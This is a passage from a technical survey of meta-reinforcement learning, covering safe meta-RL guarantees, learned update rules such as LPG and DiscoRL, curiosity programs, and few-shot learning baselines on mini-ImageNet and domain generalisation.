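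Meta-learning helps because $C$ can be small if the tasks differ in only one respect. The best earlier method of a similar kind has no training phase and needs experience that grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That product is 9,604 on a seven-by-seven grid with four actions. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that, for some task distributions, no algorithm could need much less experience than theirs.

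When tasks differ in many independent ways, $C$ can grow exponentially and training hardly helps. SCARED's grid would be an example. Standing still is a safe first policy there, but 25 obstacles can be placed on 80 squares in more than $10^{20}$ ways, and tasks that differ in the position of even one obstacle are far apart. The library would therefore have to be impossibly large.

Even with a small library, the guarantee can make the agent very slow to try a candidate. With 10 representatives, 100,000 episodes, $\gamma=0.9$, a recorded constraint value of 1 and 99% confidence, the agent would run only the cautious policy for about 68,000 episodes before it first tried a candidate, according to the algorithm's formula. With a constraint value of 5, it would need about 2,700.

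### How close the new task has to be

In the first episode, the agent has no data from the new task, so its safety comes entirely from training. The proof therefore depends on two assumptions: that a policy safe on every training task exists, and that the new task closely resembles one of them. A lemma connects the two. For any policy $\pi$ and any tasks $M$ and $M'$,

$$\big|V_c^{M}(\pi)-V_c^{M'}(\pi)\big|\le L\,d(M,M'),$$

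where $d$ is the largest difference between the tasks in any reward, any safety score or the probabilities of what happens next. A policy with margin $\xi$ in the simulator is thus safe on any task within a distance of $\xi/L$.

With $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is 190. If the margin is 1, the new task can differ by at most about 0.005, so the simulator's probabilities can be off by only about half a percentage point. The full theorem requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.0007. These figures allow for the worst possible combination of errors, and a real policy will often tolerate much larger ones.

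The theorem assumes that the new task comes from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover tasks from outside that distribution. If a real building had a hole in the floor where no simulated building had one, the cautious policy might lead the agent into it. SCARED could remember where it had been harmed, if it survived, but the policies in this library are fixed, so the agent would take the same route the next time it used that policy.

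The agent might find that its results match none of its predictions and discard every candidate. That would be a good sign that something was wrong, but the algorithm has no step for stopping or asking for help in that case. Lehman warns that simulations can leave out rare, dangerous situations that a robot later meets in the real world. Ni and Kamgarpour leave tasks from a different distribution to future work.

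### A test on a slippery grid

The experiment uses a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two columns containing dangerous squares. The tasks differ only in the slipperiness of the floor, $i$, which is the probability that a move in a random direction replaces the agent's chosen move. Values of $i$ range from 0 to 0.5 and are mostly around 0.3. The best route is a short one between the dangerous columns when the floor isn't very slippery, and a longer one around the edge when it is.

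Finding the cautious policy was easy, because a policy that is safe on the most slippery floor is safe on the others. Ni and Kamgarpour then tested the agent on ten new floors from the same distribution. They compared it with an earlier safe meta-learning method and two safe learning methods that had no training phase, all starting from the same cautious policy. Every method stayed safe, and the new method had about half the regret of the best alternative.

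"Safe" here means that the agent's expected discounted cost is at most 1.5, where entering a dangerous square has a cost of 10. An agent could enter a dangerous square five steps into the episode in a quarter of its episodes and still count as safe.

The dangerous squares are also in the same places on every floor, so the agent already knows where they are and has to learn only how much it slips. A simple program could estimate that by counting slips on the cautious route, then look up the best policy. The new algorithm may well be slower than this program, because it uses only the total reward and cost of each episode and ignores the individual slips. The experiment doesn't compare the two.

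### Averages over tasks

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a weaker guarantee with fewer conditions on the new task. Tasks arrive one after another. On each, a standard safe learning algorithm updates the policy to increase reward while the constraints hold, and to reduce constraint violations when they don't. The outer loop learns a good starting policy and step size for this algorithm.

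The theorem limits the average excess cost over $T$ tasks:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[J_t(\hat\pi_t)\big]-d_t\Big)\;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{E_T}{T}+\hat{D}^2}\right)$$

$J_t(\hat\pi_t)$ is the expected cost of the agent's policy after $M$ learning steps on task $t$, and $d_t$ is the cost limit. $E_T$ is the accumulated error in estimating the quantities that the outer loop needs from each task. $\hat{D}$ measures how far the policies learned on the different tasks are from the best shared starting point. If the tasks are very different, the guarantee is looser but still holds.

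The excess is negative when a task's expected cost is below the limit, so a low cost on one task can offset a violation on another. With a limit of 5, expected costs of 9 and 1 on two tasks give an average excess of zero. The guarantee also covers only the policy at the end of each task, so the agent may do more harm while it is still learning. Khattar and colleagues found that training from their starting policies reached high reward and low violations faster than training from simpler ones, such as an average of earlier policies. They name zero violation as a goal for future work.

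### Safety at every step of adaptation

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, do cover the policies in between. This is the earlier meta-learning method in the slippery-grid comparison. With a single cost constraint, each adaptation step changes the current policy $\pi$ like this:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)-u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

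$A(s,a)$ measures how much more reward action $a$ brings in situation $s$ than the policy's usual behaviour, and $A_c(s,a)$ does the same for cost. The weight $u$ sets how much cost matters, and a larger $\eta$ makes the change to the policy smaller. The step makes rewarding actions more likely and high-cost ones less likely.

If the current policy is safe on the task and the step is small enough, the new policy is also safe and earns at least as much reward. Repeating the step therefore produces only safe policies, as long as the first one was safe. To ensure that it is, Xu and Zhu require during training that the starting policy meet the constraint on every task in the distribution. Strict safety can reduce reward because the method has to aim below the cost limit. If the margin in their theorem were 2 and the cost limit were 10, the strictly safe version would aim for the best policy with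 a cost of at most 8. A looser version would aim for the best policy with a cost of at most 10, but its own cost could reach 12.

The update needs $A$ and $A_c$ for the new task, and Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the safety proof assumes the task is known. An agent facing an unfamiliar task would have to estimate both by acting in it, and the estimates could be wrong. The guarantee is again about expected cost, though it holds for each task separately.

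### Safety in every state

A limit on expected cost can't rule out an action entirely. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) instead require the agent to stay out of unsafe states. Reachability analysis determines which states a system can be sure of avoiding. They apply it to the agent's physical state together with its beliefs about which task it is in, because an action safe in one task may be dangerous in another.

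The central quantity is the probability of never entering an unsafe state. For an action $u$ in a combined state $s$, this is

$$Q(s,u)=g(s)\sum_{o}P(o\mid s,u)\,V(s_o),$$

where $g(s)$ is 1 if the agent is safe now and 0 otherwise, $o$ is what it might observe next, $s_o$ is its new state and updated beliefs, and $V$ is the highest probability of staying safe from there.

For example, a robot's task might be to go down one of two corridors, one of which has a hole in the floor. If each is equally likely to have the hole, walking into either gives the robot a 50% chance of staying safe. If it can first go to a spot from which it can see the hole, it will be able to choose the safe corridor whatever it sees, so the probability for that move is 1. The calculation therefore favours collecting information safely before taking a risk. Standing still also scores 1, so the robot has to maximise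 reward as well.

The theorems apply to exact beliefs over a finite set of tasks. They show how to calculate the best achievable probability of staying safe, which may be low if the agent has no safe way to find out where the danger is. In practice, neural networks estimate both the beliefs and the probability, and there is no proof that the estimates are right. When the estimate for a proposed action is too low, a second policy trained only for safety takes over, much as Grbic and Risi's instinct did.

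The main test used the simulated robot HalfCheetah, with target speeds between 0 and 3 and a speed limit of 1.5. After training on 100 targets, the agent kept its violations close to zero on 30 new targets while earning competitive rewards. PEARL, a standard meta-learning agent, often broke the limit. A version of PEARL with a penalty for expected cost broke it less often, but its violations did not fall close to zero.

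The limit was the same in every task, though, so the agent could learn it in training, and only the target speed was new. SCARED had to handle limits that changed between tasks. Li and colleagues left out the methods of Khattar and colleagues and of Xu and Zhu because they couldn't get those methods to perform well with the same amount of experience.

| Method | What the theory is about | Which policies it covers | Main condition |
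|---|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | Expected cost, averaged over tasks | The last policy on each task | Similar tasks, or the limit is loose |
| Xu and Zhu | Expected cost on each task | Every policy during adaptation | A known task and a safe starting policy |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Expected discounted cost on the new task, with high probability | Every policy tried | A task from the training distribution and a policy safe on all tasks |
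| Li and colleagues | Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | The best policy under exact beliefs, not the trained network | Correct beliefs about the possible tasks |

None of the four puts a hard limit on the total harm in an individual episode.

### Where the knowledge of danger comes from

Lehman gives three possible sources of knowledge about danger: an accurate model, labelled examples and an overseer. The first two require a lot of knowledge about the setting, and the third requires direct human involvement. If meta-learning could work without all three, an agent should be able to explore safely among dangers that nobody had described to it.

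The safety proofs for these methods all depend on assumptions about the tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour's method needs a simulator that marks every kind of harm and contains a task almost identical to the new one. Li and colleagues' method needs the real task to be among those the agent considers possible. Xu and Zhu's method needs a starting policy that is safe on every task, which can be checked only by someone who knows the tasks.

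*MESA* (2021) uses labelled data. Its outer loop learns to predict risk from stored records of several training environments, then adjusts the predictions using a small dataset from the new environment. It roughly halved violations compared with earlier algorithms, which is useful, but the remaining violations would be unacceptable if each were catastrophic.

Khattar and colleagues' method requires less advance knowledge, but its agent, like SCARED, may discover a danger by running into it. Lehman's argument concerns catastrophes rather than small, repairable harm, so this isn't a counterexample to it.

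Meta-learning makes the first of Lehman's requirements easier to meet. Designers need a range of simulated buildings that includes one very close to the building where a robot will work, rather than an accurate model of that particular building. The robot can then work out which of these buildings it is in. People similarly use past experience to imagine whether a new action would be disastrous before trying it.

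The proofs assume that the range is wide enough, and the hard part is knowing whether it is. Lehman's third option, an overseer, could help most here. A robot that had ruled out every task in its library could stop and call a person instead of continuing with a policy that was safe only in simulation.

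## DiscoRL and other learned update rules

Each agent described so far learned to act in one family of tasks. RL² starts a new maze with a network that is already good at searching mazes, and Ni and Kamgarpour's agent has a library of policies for floors like those in its simulator. Neither helps in a game with different controls, because a trained network works only with particular inputs and actions.

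An outer loop can instead learn an update rule for an agent's weights. In each task, the rule trains a new agent from random weights. The rule doesn't choose actions and doesn't need the agent's observations as input, so the same rule can train a table of probabilities in a grid world or an image-processing network in an Atari game. A learned rule might therefore transfer much further than a strategy held in memory.

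A learned update rule also carries less knowledge into each task than a memory-based agent does. A memory-based agent can find its way around a new maze within an episode or two, whereas an agent trained by a learned rule starts from scratch and may need millions of steps. The fair comparison is therefore with hand-designed algorithms that also train agents from scratch, usually A2C, PPO and DQN. A2C and PPO adjust how likely the agent is to take each action, while DQN trains the agent to predict how much reward each action will lead to.

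### Learned Policy Gradient

A2C and PPO both build on a rule called the policy gradient. After the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the rule changes the agent's weights $\theta$ like this:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the agent gave to action $a$ in state $s$, and $A$ is how much better the outcome was than the agent expected. The update makes the action more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The expectation comes from a value function, which predicts future reward from each state.

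Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, left it to an outer loop to find replacements for both $A$ and the value function. Their agent outputs action probabilities and also a vector $y$ of 30 numbers with no set meaning. The learned rule, called Learned Policy Gradient or LPG, is a recurrent network that works through 20 steps of experience from last to first. Its main inputs at each step are the reward, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's vectors before and after the action. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, which change the agent's weights as follows:

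$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

The number $\hat\pi$ replaces $A$. The second term moves the agent's vector towards the target, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The vector doesn't directly affect behaviour, so it is useful only if the outer loop learns to use it to calculate $\hat\pi$.

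The outer loop produced something like a value function, although nobody had built in the idea that one would help. After training, a small network could predict the true value of a situation from $y$ almost as accurately as from a standard method's estimates. It could also predict values over shorter horizons, which the standard estimates didn't contain.

The training tasks were 15 toy environments. Some were grid worlds with objects to collect or avoid, and others were chains in which the agent's first choice decided a reward many steps later. LPG beat A2C on most of them. Oh and colleagues then used LPG to train agents on 57 Atari games, which is a new-family test. The agents outperformed people on 14 games, which is surprising for a rule trained mostly on tiny grids. A2C was better overall, however. Atari wasn't completely new to LPG, because the researchers had picked the final version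 of the rule and its settings by their results on two of the games.

### Which training tasks make a rule transfer

Agents trained with LPG did better on Atari when the rule had been trained on more toy environments, and adding the delayed-reward chains helped a lot. But Oh and colleagues tried only three sets of environments, so they couldn't separate the effect of more environments from the effect of better ones.

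Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, did separate them. They trained LPG on varying numbers of random grid-world levels and tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Scores rose with the number of levels, but training on five levels hand-designed to pose specific difficulties, such as delayed or unpredictable rewards, worked better than training on 64 random ones.

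Many random levels are trivial or impossible, and interesting ones, such as mazes, are rare. Jackson and colleagues' system, GROOVE, finds useful levels by training two agents on the same level, one with the learned rule and the other with A2C. If the A2C agent scores 0.9 and the other scores 0.4, the learned rule has room to improve on that level, and GROOVE stores the level for reuse. On an impossible level both agents score 0, so there is no reason to keep the level.

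After training only on grid worlds, GROOVE scored higher than LPG on 39 Atari games and lower on 17, though both did worse than the best hand-designed algorithms. The gain was less clear on four games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels for each game, where GROOVE scored higher on two, lower on one and tied on one.

Surprisingly, comparing against A2C was a better way to choose levels than comparing against a perfect player. Jackson and colleagues suspect that a perfect player's advantage is largest on artificially difficult levels, whereas A2C's advantage identifies levels that a general algorithm can learn. GROOVE therefore still relies on a hand-designed algorithm to find its training tasks.

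### Curiosity as a short program

In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) used an outer loop to search for a smaller component, a program that gives agents a curiosity bonus while they learn with ordinary PPO. Each program combines up to seven building blocks, such as small networks and stores of past observations. The researchers found about 52,000 usable programs and tried half of them in a grid world, scoring each by the number of different squares its agent visited. Theirs is the only outer loop in this section that rewarded exploration directly.

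The best program, which used five blocks, trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows, and gives the agent a bonus when the prediction changes a lot from one step to the next. Of the top 16 programs, 13 were variants of this one. Alet and colleagues knew of no earlier method like it.

They then tested the top programs on tasks with different observations and actions: landing a spacecraft, swinging up a two-part pendulum, and controlling two simulated walking robots called Hopper and Ant. The agent's reward was mostly the curiosity bonus at first and shifted gradually to the task's own reward. The researchers had found the formula for this shift on the landing task, so the other three are cleaner tests. These are the ranges they reported for average reward with the robots:

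| Source of the bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Programs found by search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Published hand-designed methods | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The programs matched the published methods on the robots and the landing task and beat them on the pendulum. Transfer from one grid world to walking robots is impressive, but people had helped the search a lot by choosing the building blocks, partly by looking at existing curiosity methods. The blocks could express several of those methods.

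### A network or code?

A short program may transfer well, partly because it has less room than a network to fit the details of its training tasks. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* compares several ways of obtaining an update rule: training a network, training a second network to imitate the first, converting the network into a formula, and asking a language model to write code. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, started from a hand-designed algorithm and proposed changes after seeing how earlier versions had performed.

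In two cases, the rule that generalised best was the one that had moved least from a hand-designed starting point. For a learned replacement for one part of PPO, the language model's code stayed close to the original formula, and it did worst on the training tasks but best on new ones. For OPEN, the learned rule from Goldie, Lu and colleagues that can add randomness to its updates, a trained network did well on its training tasks but overfitted to them. The language model's version, which was very similar to the standard optimiser Adam, did better on other tasks.

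The researchers tuned the learning rates of the language model's rules for each test environment, which gave it one advantage in the comparison. Each method also had only one training run per rule. The language model failed badly on a version of OPEN without memory because it couldn't make good use of the rule's many inputs. Converting networks into formulas rarely helped. Training a network was the only method that handled long training runs and many inputs.

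*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to evolve complete update rules in code. It keeps the agent's network and optimiser the same for every rule, so any difference in results should come from the rule.

### How DiscoRL works

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took the network approach much further in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*. Their method, DiscoRL, keeps LPG's central idea but learns from complex games instead of toy tasks. Discovery works like this:

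1. Create a large population of agents, each in its own environment. They all share one meta-network, which is the update rule and starts with random weights.
2. Let each agent act for a while. It outputs action probabilities, ordinary predictions such as the value of an action, and extra predictions that have no set meaning.
3. Give the meta-network the agent's rewards and outputs. It sets targets for the agent's action probabilities and its extra predictions, and the agent's weights change to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
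4. After some of these updates, measure how much reward the agents earn. Then work backwards through the updates to calculate how a small change to each weight in the meta-network would have affected that reward. The result is called the meta-gradient.
5. Adjust the meta-network in the direction that would have increased reward across the population, and repeat. When an agent reaches the end of its allotted training, replace it with a new one.

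At first the targets are meaningless and the agents learn nothing. Over time the meta-network gets better at training them. After discovery, the researchers freeze the meta-network's weights and use it to train new agents.

The extra predictions came to contain information about events moderately far ahead, including large rewards and how random the agent's choices would be. An ordinary value function, the concept LPG rediscovered, predicts only total future reward, so the outer loop had produced predictions that went beyond it.

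### DiscoRL's results on old and new games

Oh and colleagues produced two versions of the rule, each named after the number of environments used to discover it. Disco57 was discovered on 57 Atari games, and Disco103 on those games plus the 16 ProcGen games and the 30 tasks of DMLab-30, which take place in 3D worlds.

| Benchmark | For Disco57 | For Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | used in discovery | used in discovery |
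| ProcGen and DMLab-30 | new | used in discovery |
| Crafter (survival), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban | new | new |

The most prominent result is Disco57's Atari score, which *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, gives as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester 1. The score is an interquartile mean, the average after leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the scores.

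Disco57 was discovered on those same 57 games, so this evaluation used new agents but no new games and doesn't even amount to a within-range test. The score does show that an outer loop can find a rule that beats hand-designed ones on its training tasks, which LPG had managed only on toy problems. The hand-designed algorithms had a similar advantage, since researchers had spent years refining them on Atari.

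The cells marked "new" are the evidence of transfer. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL does well in environments with radically different observations and actions, and that it outperforms or is competitive with the best existing methods across the benchmarks. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) describes Disco103 as matching or surpassing hand-designed policy-gradient methods on Crafter, which neither version had trained on. DiscoRL also worked for agents with far more weights and training data than those used in discovery. It transfers much better than LPG did, and to a wider range of tasks than any memory-based agent described so far.

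Disco103 is the stronger of the two rules, and Oh and colleagues found that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments. The comparison between 57 and 103 environments can't separate these effects, because the added ProcGen and DMLab-30 environments were also more challenging than Atari. GROOVE's grid-world experiments are better evidence for the effect of variety alone, though on a far smaller scale.

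### Random games as training tasks

If varied environments make better rules, the supply of environments may limit progress, since people have to design each game. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested whether random neural networks could generate the games instead. In each game, one network determines how a list of 32 numbers changes after each of four possible actions. A second picks an action for each situation, and the agent loses half a point whenever it takes a different one. A third scores the resulting numbers. Gaspard kept only games that a relative of DQN could learn to play better than a fixed routine, and used 16 of them to discover a rule with DiscoRL's method.

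The discovered rule trained agents better than its untrained starting point on all 26 test games. These included four random games that it hadn't trained on, where it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, and six games made by people. The average scores on those six were lower than DQN's every time:

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
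| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN's discovery took far less training than DiscoRL's. It used 225 million steps, while Disco57 needed about 34 billion to reach its best rule, and Disco103 used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours. Gaspard made only one discovery run, so we can't tell whether more training would close the gap or whether the random games lack something important. These games last only 128 steps and give a reward at every step, so they may offer little practice with delayed rewards.

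In the table, Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six games and was barely better than an untrained rule on Breakout, one of the games used in its discovery. The agents in this comparison were small networks that received the console's memory contents instead of images and trained for 4 million steps, whereas Oh and colleagues' Atari agents were large image-processing networks that trained for 200 million. Disco103's advantage evidently depends on the kind of agent and the length of training as well as the game.

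### Disco103 when conditions change

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested how Disco103 handles changes in simple games. The rule has a memory that lasts throughout an agent's training, which helped it adjust to the size of rewards. In Catch, where a paddle catches a falling ball, the agent learned well even when rewards were a thousandth or a thousand times their usual size. When Luo kept resetting the memory, the agent could still handle the larger rewards but failed when rewards were smaller than usual.

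Other tests changed the game partway through training. After Luo reversed what the agent saw, Disco103 recovered to 99% of the best possible score, while A2C recovered to 33%. When the controls in a simplified Breakout were reversed, Disco103 ended with a score of 8.8, down from 9.8 before the change, while A2C and PPO ended at about 5.

Disco103 also recovered much faster than DQN when the controls in Catch were reversed. Both methods train repeatedly on stored past experience, and DQN was slower because its store held more out-of-date experience. With stores of equal size, DQN recovered slightly faster, and clearing the stores at the moment of the change increased its lead, so the original difference is not evidence that the learned rule is more adaptable.

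Luo and Li tested a more complicated change, in which the agent has a partner that is also learning. Every environment used to discover Disco103 had a single agent, so this was a new kind of problem for it. In *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen, a multi-agent version of PPO called MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Even so, training left both agents worse with unfamiliar partners than they were at the start, MAPPO by 9.8 points and Disco103 by about 3.4.

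Team scores can hide this kind of failure. After brief training on a navigation task, the team with Disco103 scored 1.07 points higher. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the team scored 0.12 points lower than before training. The improvement had come from the partner, or from the two adapting to each other.

### Does a learned rule explore better?

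Generalisation is the only one of the four problems that most of these studies measured. Atari scores are a poor measure of exploration, because agents can do well in many of the games by trying random actions and repeating whatever works. That approach fails in Montezuma's Revenge, the one Atari game on which GROOVE and LPG tied, most likely because neither agent ever found a reward. Disco57's score of 13.86 wouldn't reveal a similar failure, since it ignores the worst quarter of results. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) notes that most hand-designed curiosity methods also fail to score in the game.

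Luo tested exploration directly with DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row at every step and moves either left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right-hand corner. To reach it, the agent must move right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. At depth 12, Disco103 solved the task in 12 of 15 runs, and A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. None of the three was reliable in deeper grids. The deepest grid PPO solved in most runs had a depth of 8.

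A second experiment separated finding the reward from learning to return to it, and gave each agent 12,000 episodes. At depth 12, a player who moves at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching the corner in any one episode, so the chance of getting there at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4096}\right)^{12000}\approx 0.95.$$

A2C found the reward in all 15 runs, but Disco103 found it in only 11, fewer than expected from random moves. Although the rule was discovered in 103 varied environments, it explored no better here than methods that rely on random actions. Perhaps it trained its agent to avoid the small penalty for moving right before the agent had found the reward at the end.

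The design that lets a rule transfer may be part of the reason. LPG works with any kind of observation because it never receives one, but this also means it cannot directly detect when the agent has reached somewhere new. Alet and colleagues made this criticism of a similar learned rule. Their own programs take in observations and adapt by using whatever type of network suits the task.

The outer loop may also fail to reward exploration. LPG's outer loop works backwards through only five agent updates at a time to save memory. If exploring now leads to a discovery a thousand updates later, very little credit reaches the part of the rule that encouraged the exploration. Oh and colleagues also added a term that rewards LPG for keeping its agents' behaviour varied, so some of the exploration was designed by hand.

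None of these studies tested whether a learned rule makes an agent easier or harder to fool by tampering with its inputs, and none measured harm separately from reward. Luo and Li came closest to measuring harm when they recorded how often the cooks in *Overcooked* collided or blocked each other. With unfamiliar partners, the rate was 28% for MAPPO and 13% for Disco103, but the researchers hadn't trained either agent specifically to avoid collisions.

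More fundamentally, learned rules look poorly suited to safe exploration because each new agent starts with random weights. A robot would begin by moving at random, with no inherited caution about stairs or people. If the outer loop counted harm and the rule received it as an input, the rule could perhaps carry over a way of reacting to harm, such as changing behaviour sharply after a single accident. As with SCARED, though, the agent would need to have an accident before it could learn from it.

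## Few-shot learning compared with ordinary training

Agents trained by a learned update rule may need millions of steps, whereas a few-shot learner gets only a handful of labelled examples. Researchers have developed many meta-learning methods for few-shot learning, including MAML.

A meta-learner could succeed because it has learned how to learn or just because it has seen more varied data, so the fair comparison is with ordinary training on the same data.

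### A five-way, one-shot task

A common test uses mini-ImageNet, a collection of 100 classes with 600 photographs each. Researchers typically use 64 classes for training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for the final test.

Each test task uses five of the 20 test classes, chosen at random, such as frogs, cupcakes, phones, boats and pumpkins. The learner gets one labelled photograph of each and then must sort new photographs into the five classes. The task is "five-way" because there are five classes and "one-shot" because there is one example of each. Random guessing would score 20%. In the five-shot version, the learner gets five examples of each class.

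The outer loop trains on many tasks of the same form, made from the 64 training classes. Class numbers change from task to task, so class 1 might be dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. The test classes are new but come from the same collection, so this is a within-range test.

### Good features or fast learning?

A network could succeed at these tasks by changing a lot in response to the five photographs. Or it could already have good features, which are internal measurements of properties such as shape and texture that separate frogs from cupcakes. It would then only have to attach the right labels.

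In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested whether MAML succeeds by learning quickly on each new task or by reusing features it has already learned. They trained a network with MAML as usual, but during the test tasks they let the inner loop adjust only the last layer instead of every layer. One-shot accuracy fell only slightly, from 46.9% to 46.3%, and five-shot accuracy fell from 63.1% to 61.0%.

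ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop) removes most of the inner loop from training as well, so that only the last layer adapts to each task. A third version, NIL (No Inner Loop), takes a network trained with ANIL and removes the last layer at test time. It classifies each new photograph by comparing its features with those of the labelled photographs, giving more weight to the labels of the most similar ones.

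| Method | What changes during a test task | One-shot accuracy | Five-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | All layers | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| ANIL | The last layer | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL | No weights | 48.0% | 62.2% |

ANIL also did at least as well as MAML on three simple reinforcement-learning problems. In one, where a simulated robot has to run in a particular direction, ANIL's average reward was 363 against MAML's 170. Nearly all of MAML's success on these benchmarks therefore came from the features it started each task with.

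The outer loop was still useful because it had produced those features. When Raghu and colleagues applied NIL's similarity rule to features from different networks, those from MAML scored 48.4% on one-shot tasks, those from an ordinary classifier trained on all the training classes scored 39.7%, and those from an untrained network scored 32.9%.

A network trained on all the tasks at once, with no way of adapting to each, scored 26.5%, worse than no training at all. Class 1 might be dogs in one task and aeroplanes in another, so a network that can't use the labelled examples has nothing consistent to learn and is therefore a poor baseline.

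The ordinary classifier is a fairer comparison, and *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that researchers had been underestimating it. The paper's baseline learns all the training classes at once. For each test task, it keeps its features fixed and trains a new last layer on the labelled photographs.

Earlier versions of this baseline had not used data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images. Adding it raised five-shot accuracy from 54.5% to 62.5%, a gain twice as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four meta-learning methods in the same test. Raghu and colleagues' ordinary classifier scored 54.4% on five-shot tasks, close to the baseline's score without augmentation, so better training might have narrowed MAML's lead in that comparison too.

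Chen and colleagues also tried a second baseline, whose last layer classifies each photograph by the angle between its features and a stored direction for each class. This encourages the network to produce similar features for photographs of the same class. Of the four meta-learning methods, MatchingNet, ProtoNet and RelationNet learn to compare new photographs with the labelled ones, and the fourth is MAML. The last column of the table shows results for networks trained on mini-ImageNet and then tested on distinguishing bird species. These networks were deeper than those in the other two columns.

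| Method | Mini-ImageNet, one-shot | Mini-ImageNet, five-shot | Birds after mini-ImageNet, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, new last layer | 42.1% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Ordinary training, comparing angles | 48.2% | 66.4% | 62.0% |
| MatchingNet | 48.1% | 63.5% | 53.1% |
| ProtoNet | 44.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| MAML | 46.5% | 62.7% | 51.3% |
| RelationNet | 49.3% | 66.6% | 57.7% |

The plain baseline, the simplest form of ordinary training, was the worst method on one-shot tasks. The small change to its last layer removed most of meta-learning's advantage over it. Deeper networks also narrowed the gaps between methods when the training and test photographs were all of birds.

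### When the images change

The bird column is an out-of-range test, and the plain baseline beat every meta-learner on it. Chen and colleagues explain that the meta-learners had trained only on tasks from one collection, so they had not learned to adapt to very different ones. The baseline trains its new last layer for 100 steps, whereas MAML's inner loop takes only a few. When the researchers gave MAML 100 steps as well, its accuracy on the birds improved a lot.

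The amount of adaptation that suits familiar tasks may therefore be too little for unfamiliar ones. The tests in which ANIL and NIL matched MAML all used familiar kinds of task, so they don't show whether the two methods would match it on unfamiliar ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes evidence that changing the features can matter more on unfamiliar tasks. BOIL, a variant of MAML whose inner loop changes every layer except the last, beat both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset.

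A harder problem is to cope with a new kind of image without any labelled examples of it. A network might learn to recognise dogs and guitars in photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then have to recognise them in sketches. Each style of image is called a domain. MLDG (Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization) adapts MAML to this problem by rehearsing the change of domain during training. At each step it divides the training domains into two groups and minimises

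$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big),$$

where $F$ is the error on the first group and $G$ the error on the second. The expression inside $G$ is the network's weights after one learning step of size $\alpha$ on the first group, and $\beta$ sets how much the second group counts. The network is therefore rewarded for learning things from photographs and paintings that also help with cartoons.

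Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) compared MLDG and seven other specialised methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images. They held out one domain at a time from training and gave every method the same kind of network and the same number of attempts at finding good settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

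With no examples from the hidden domain, it isn't obvious how to choose a method's settings, and researchers who peek at the test domain can flatter their own method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore used three rules for choosing them, the last of which does peek and serves only as a reference. These are the average accuracies on the hidden domains:

| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | MLDG |
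|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.2% |
| Images from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 69.1% |

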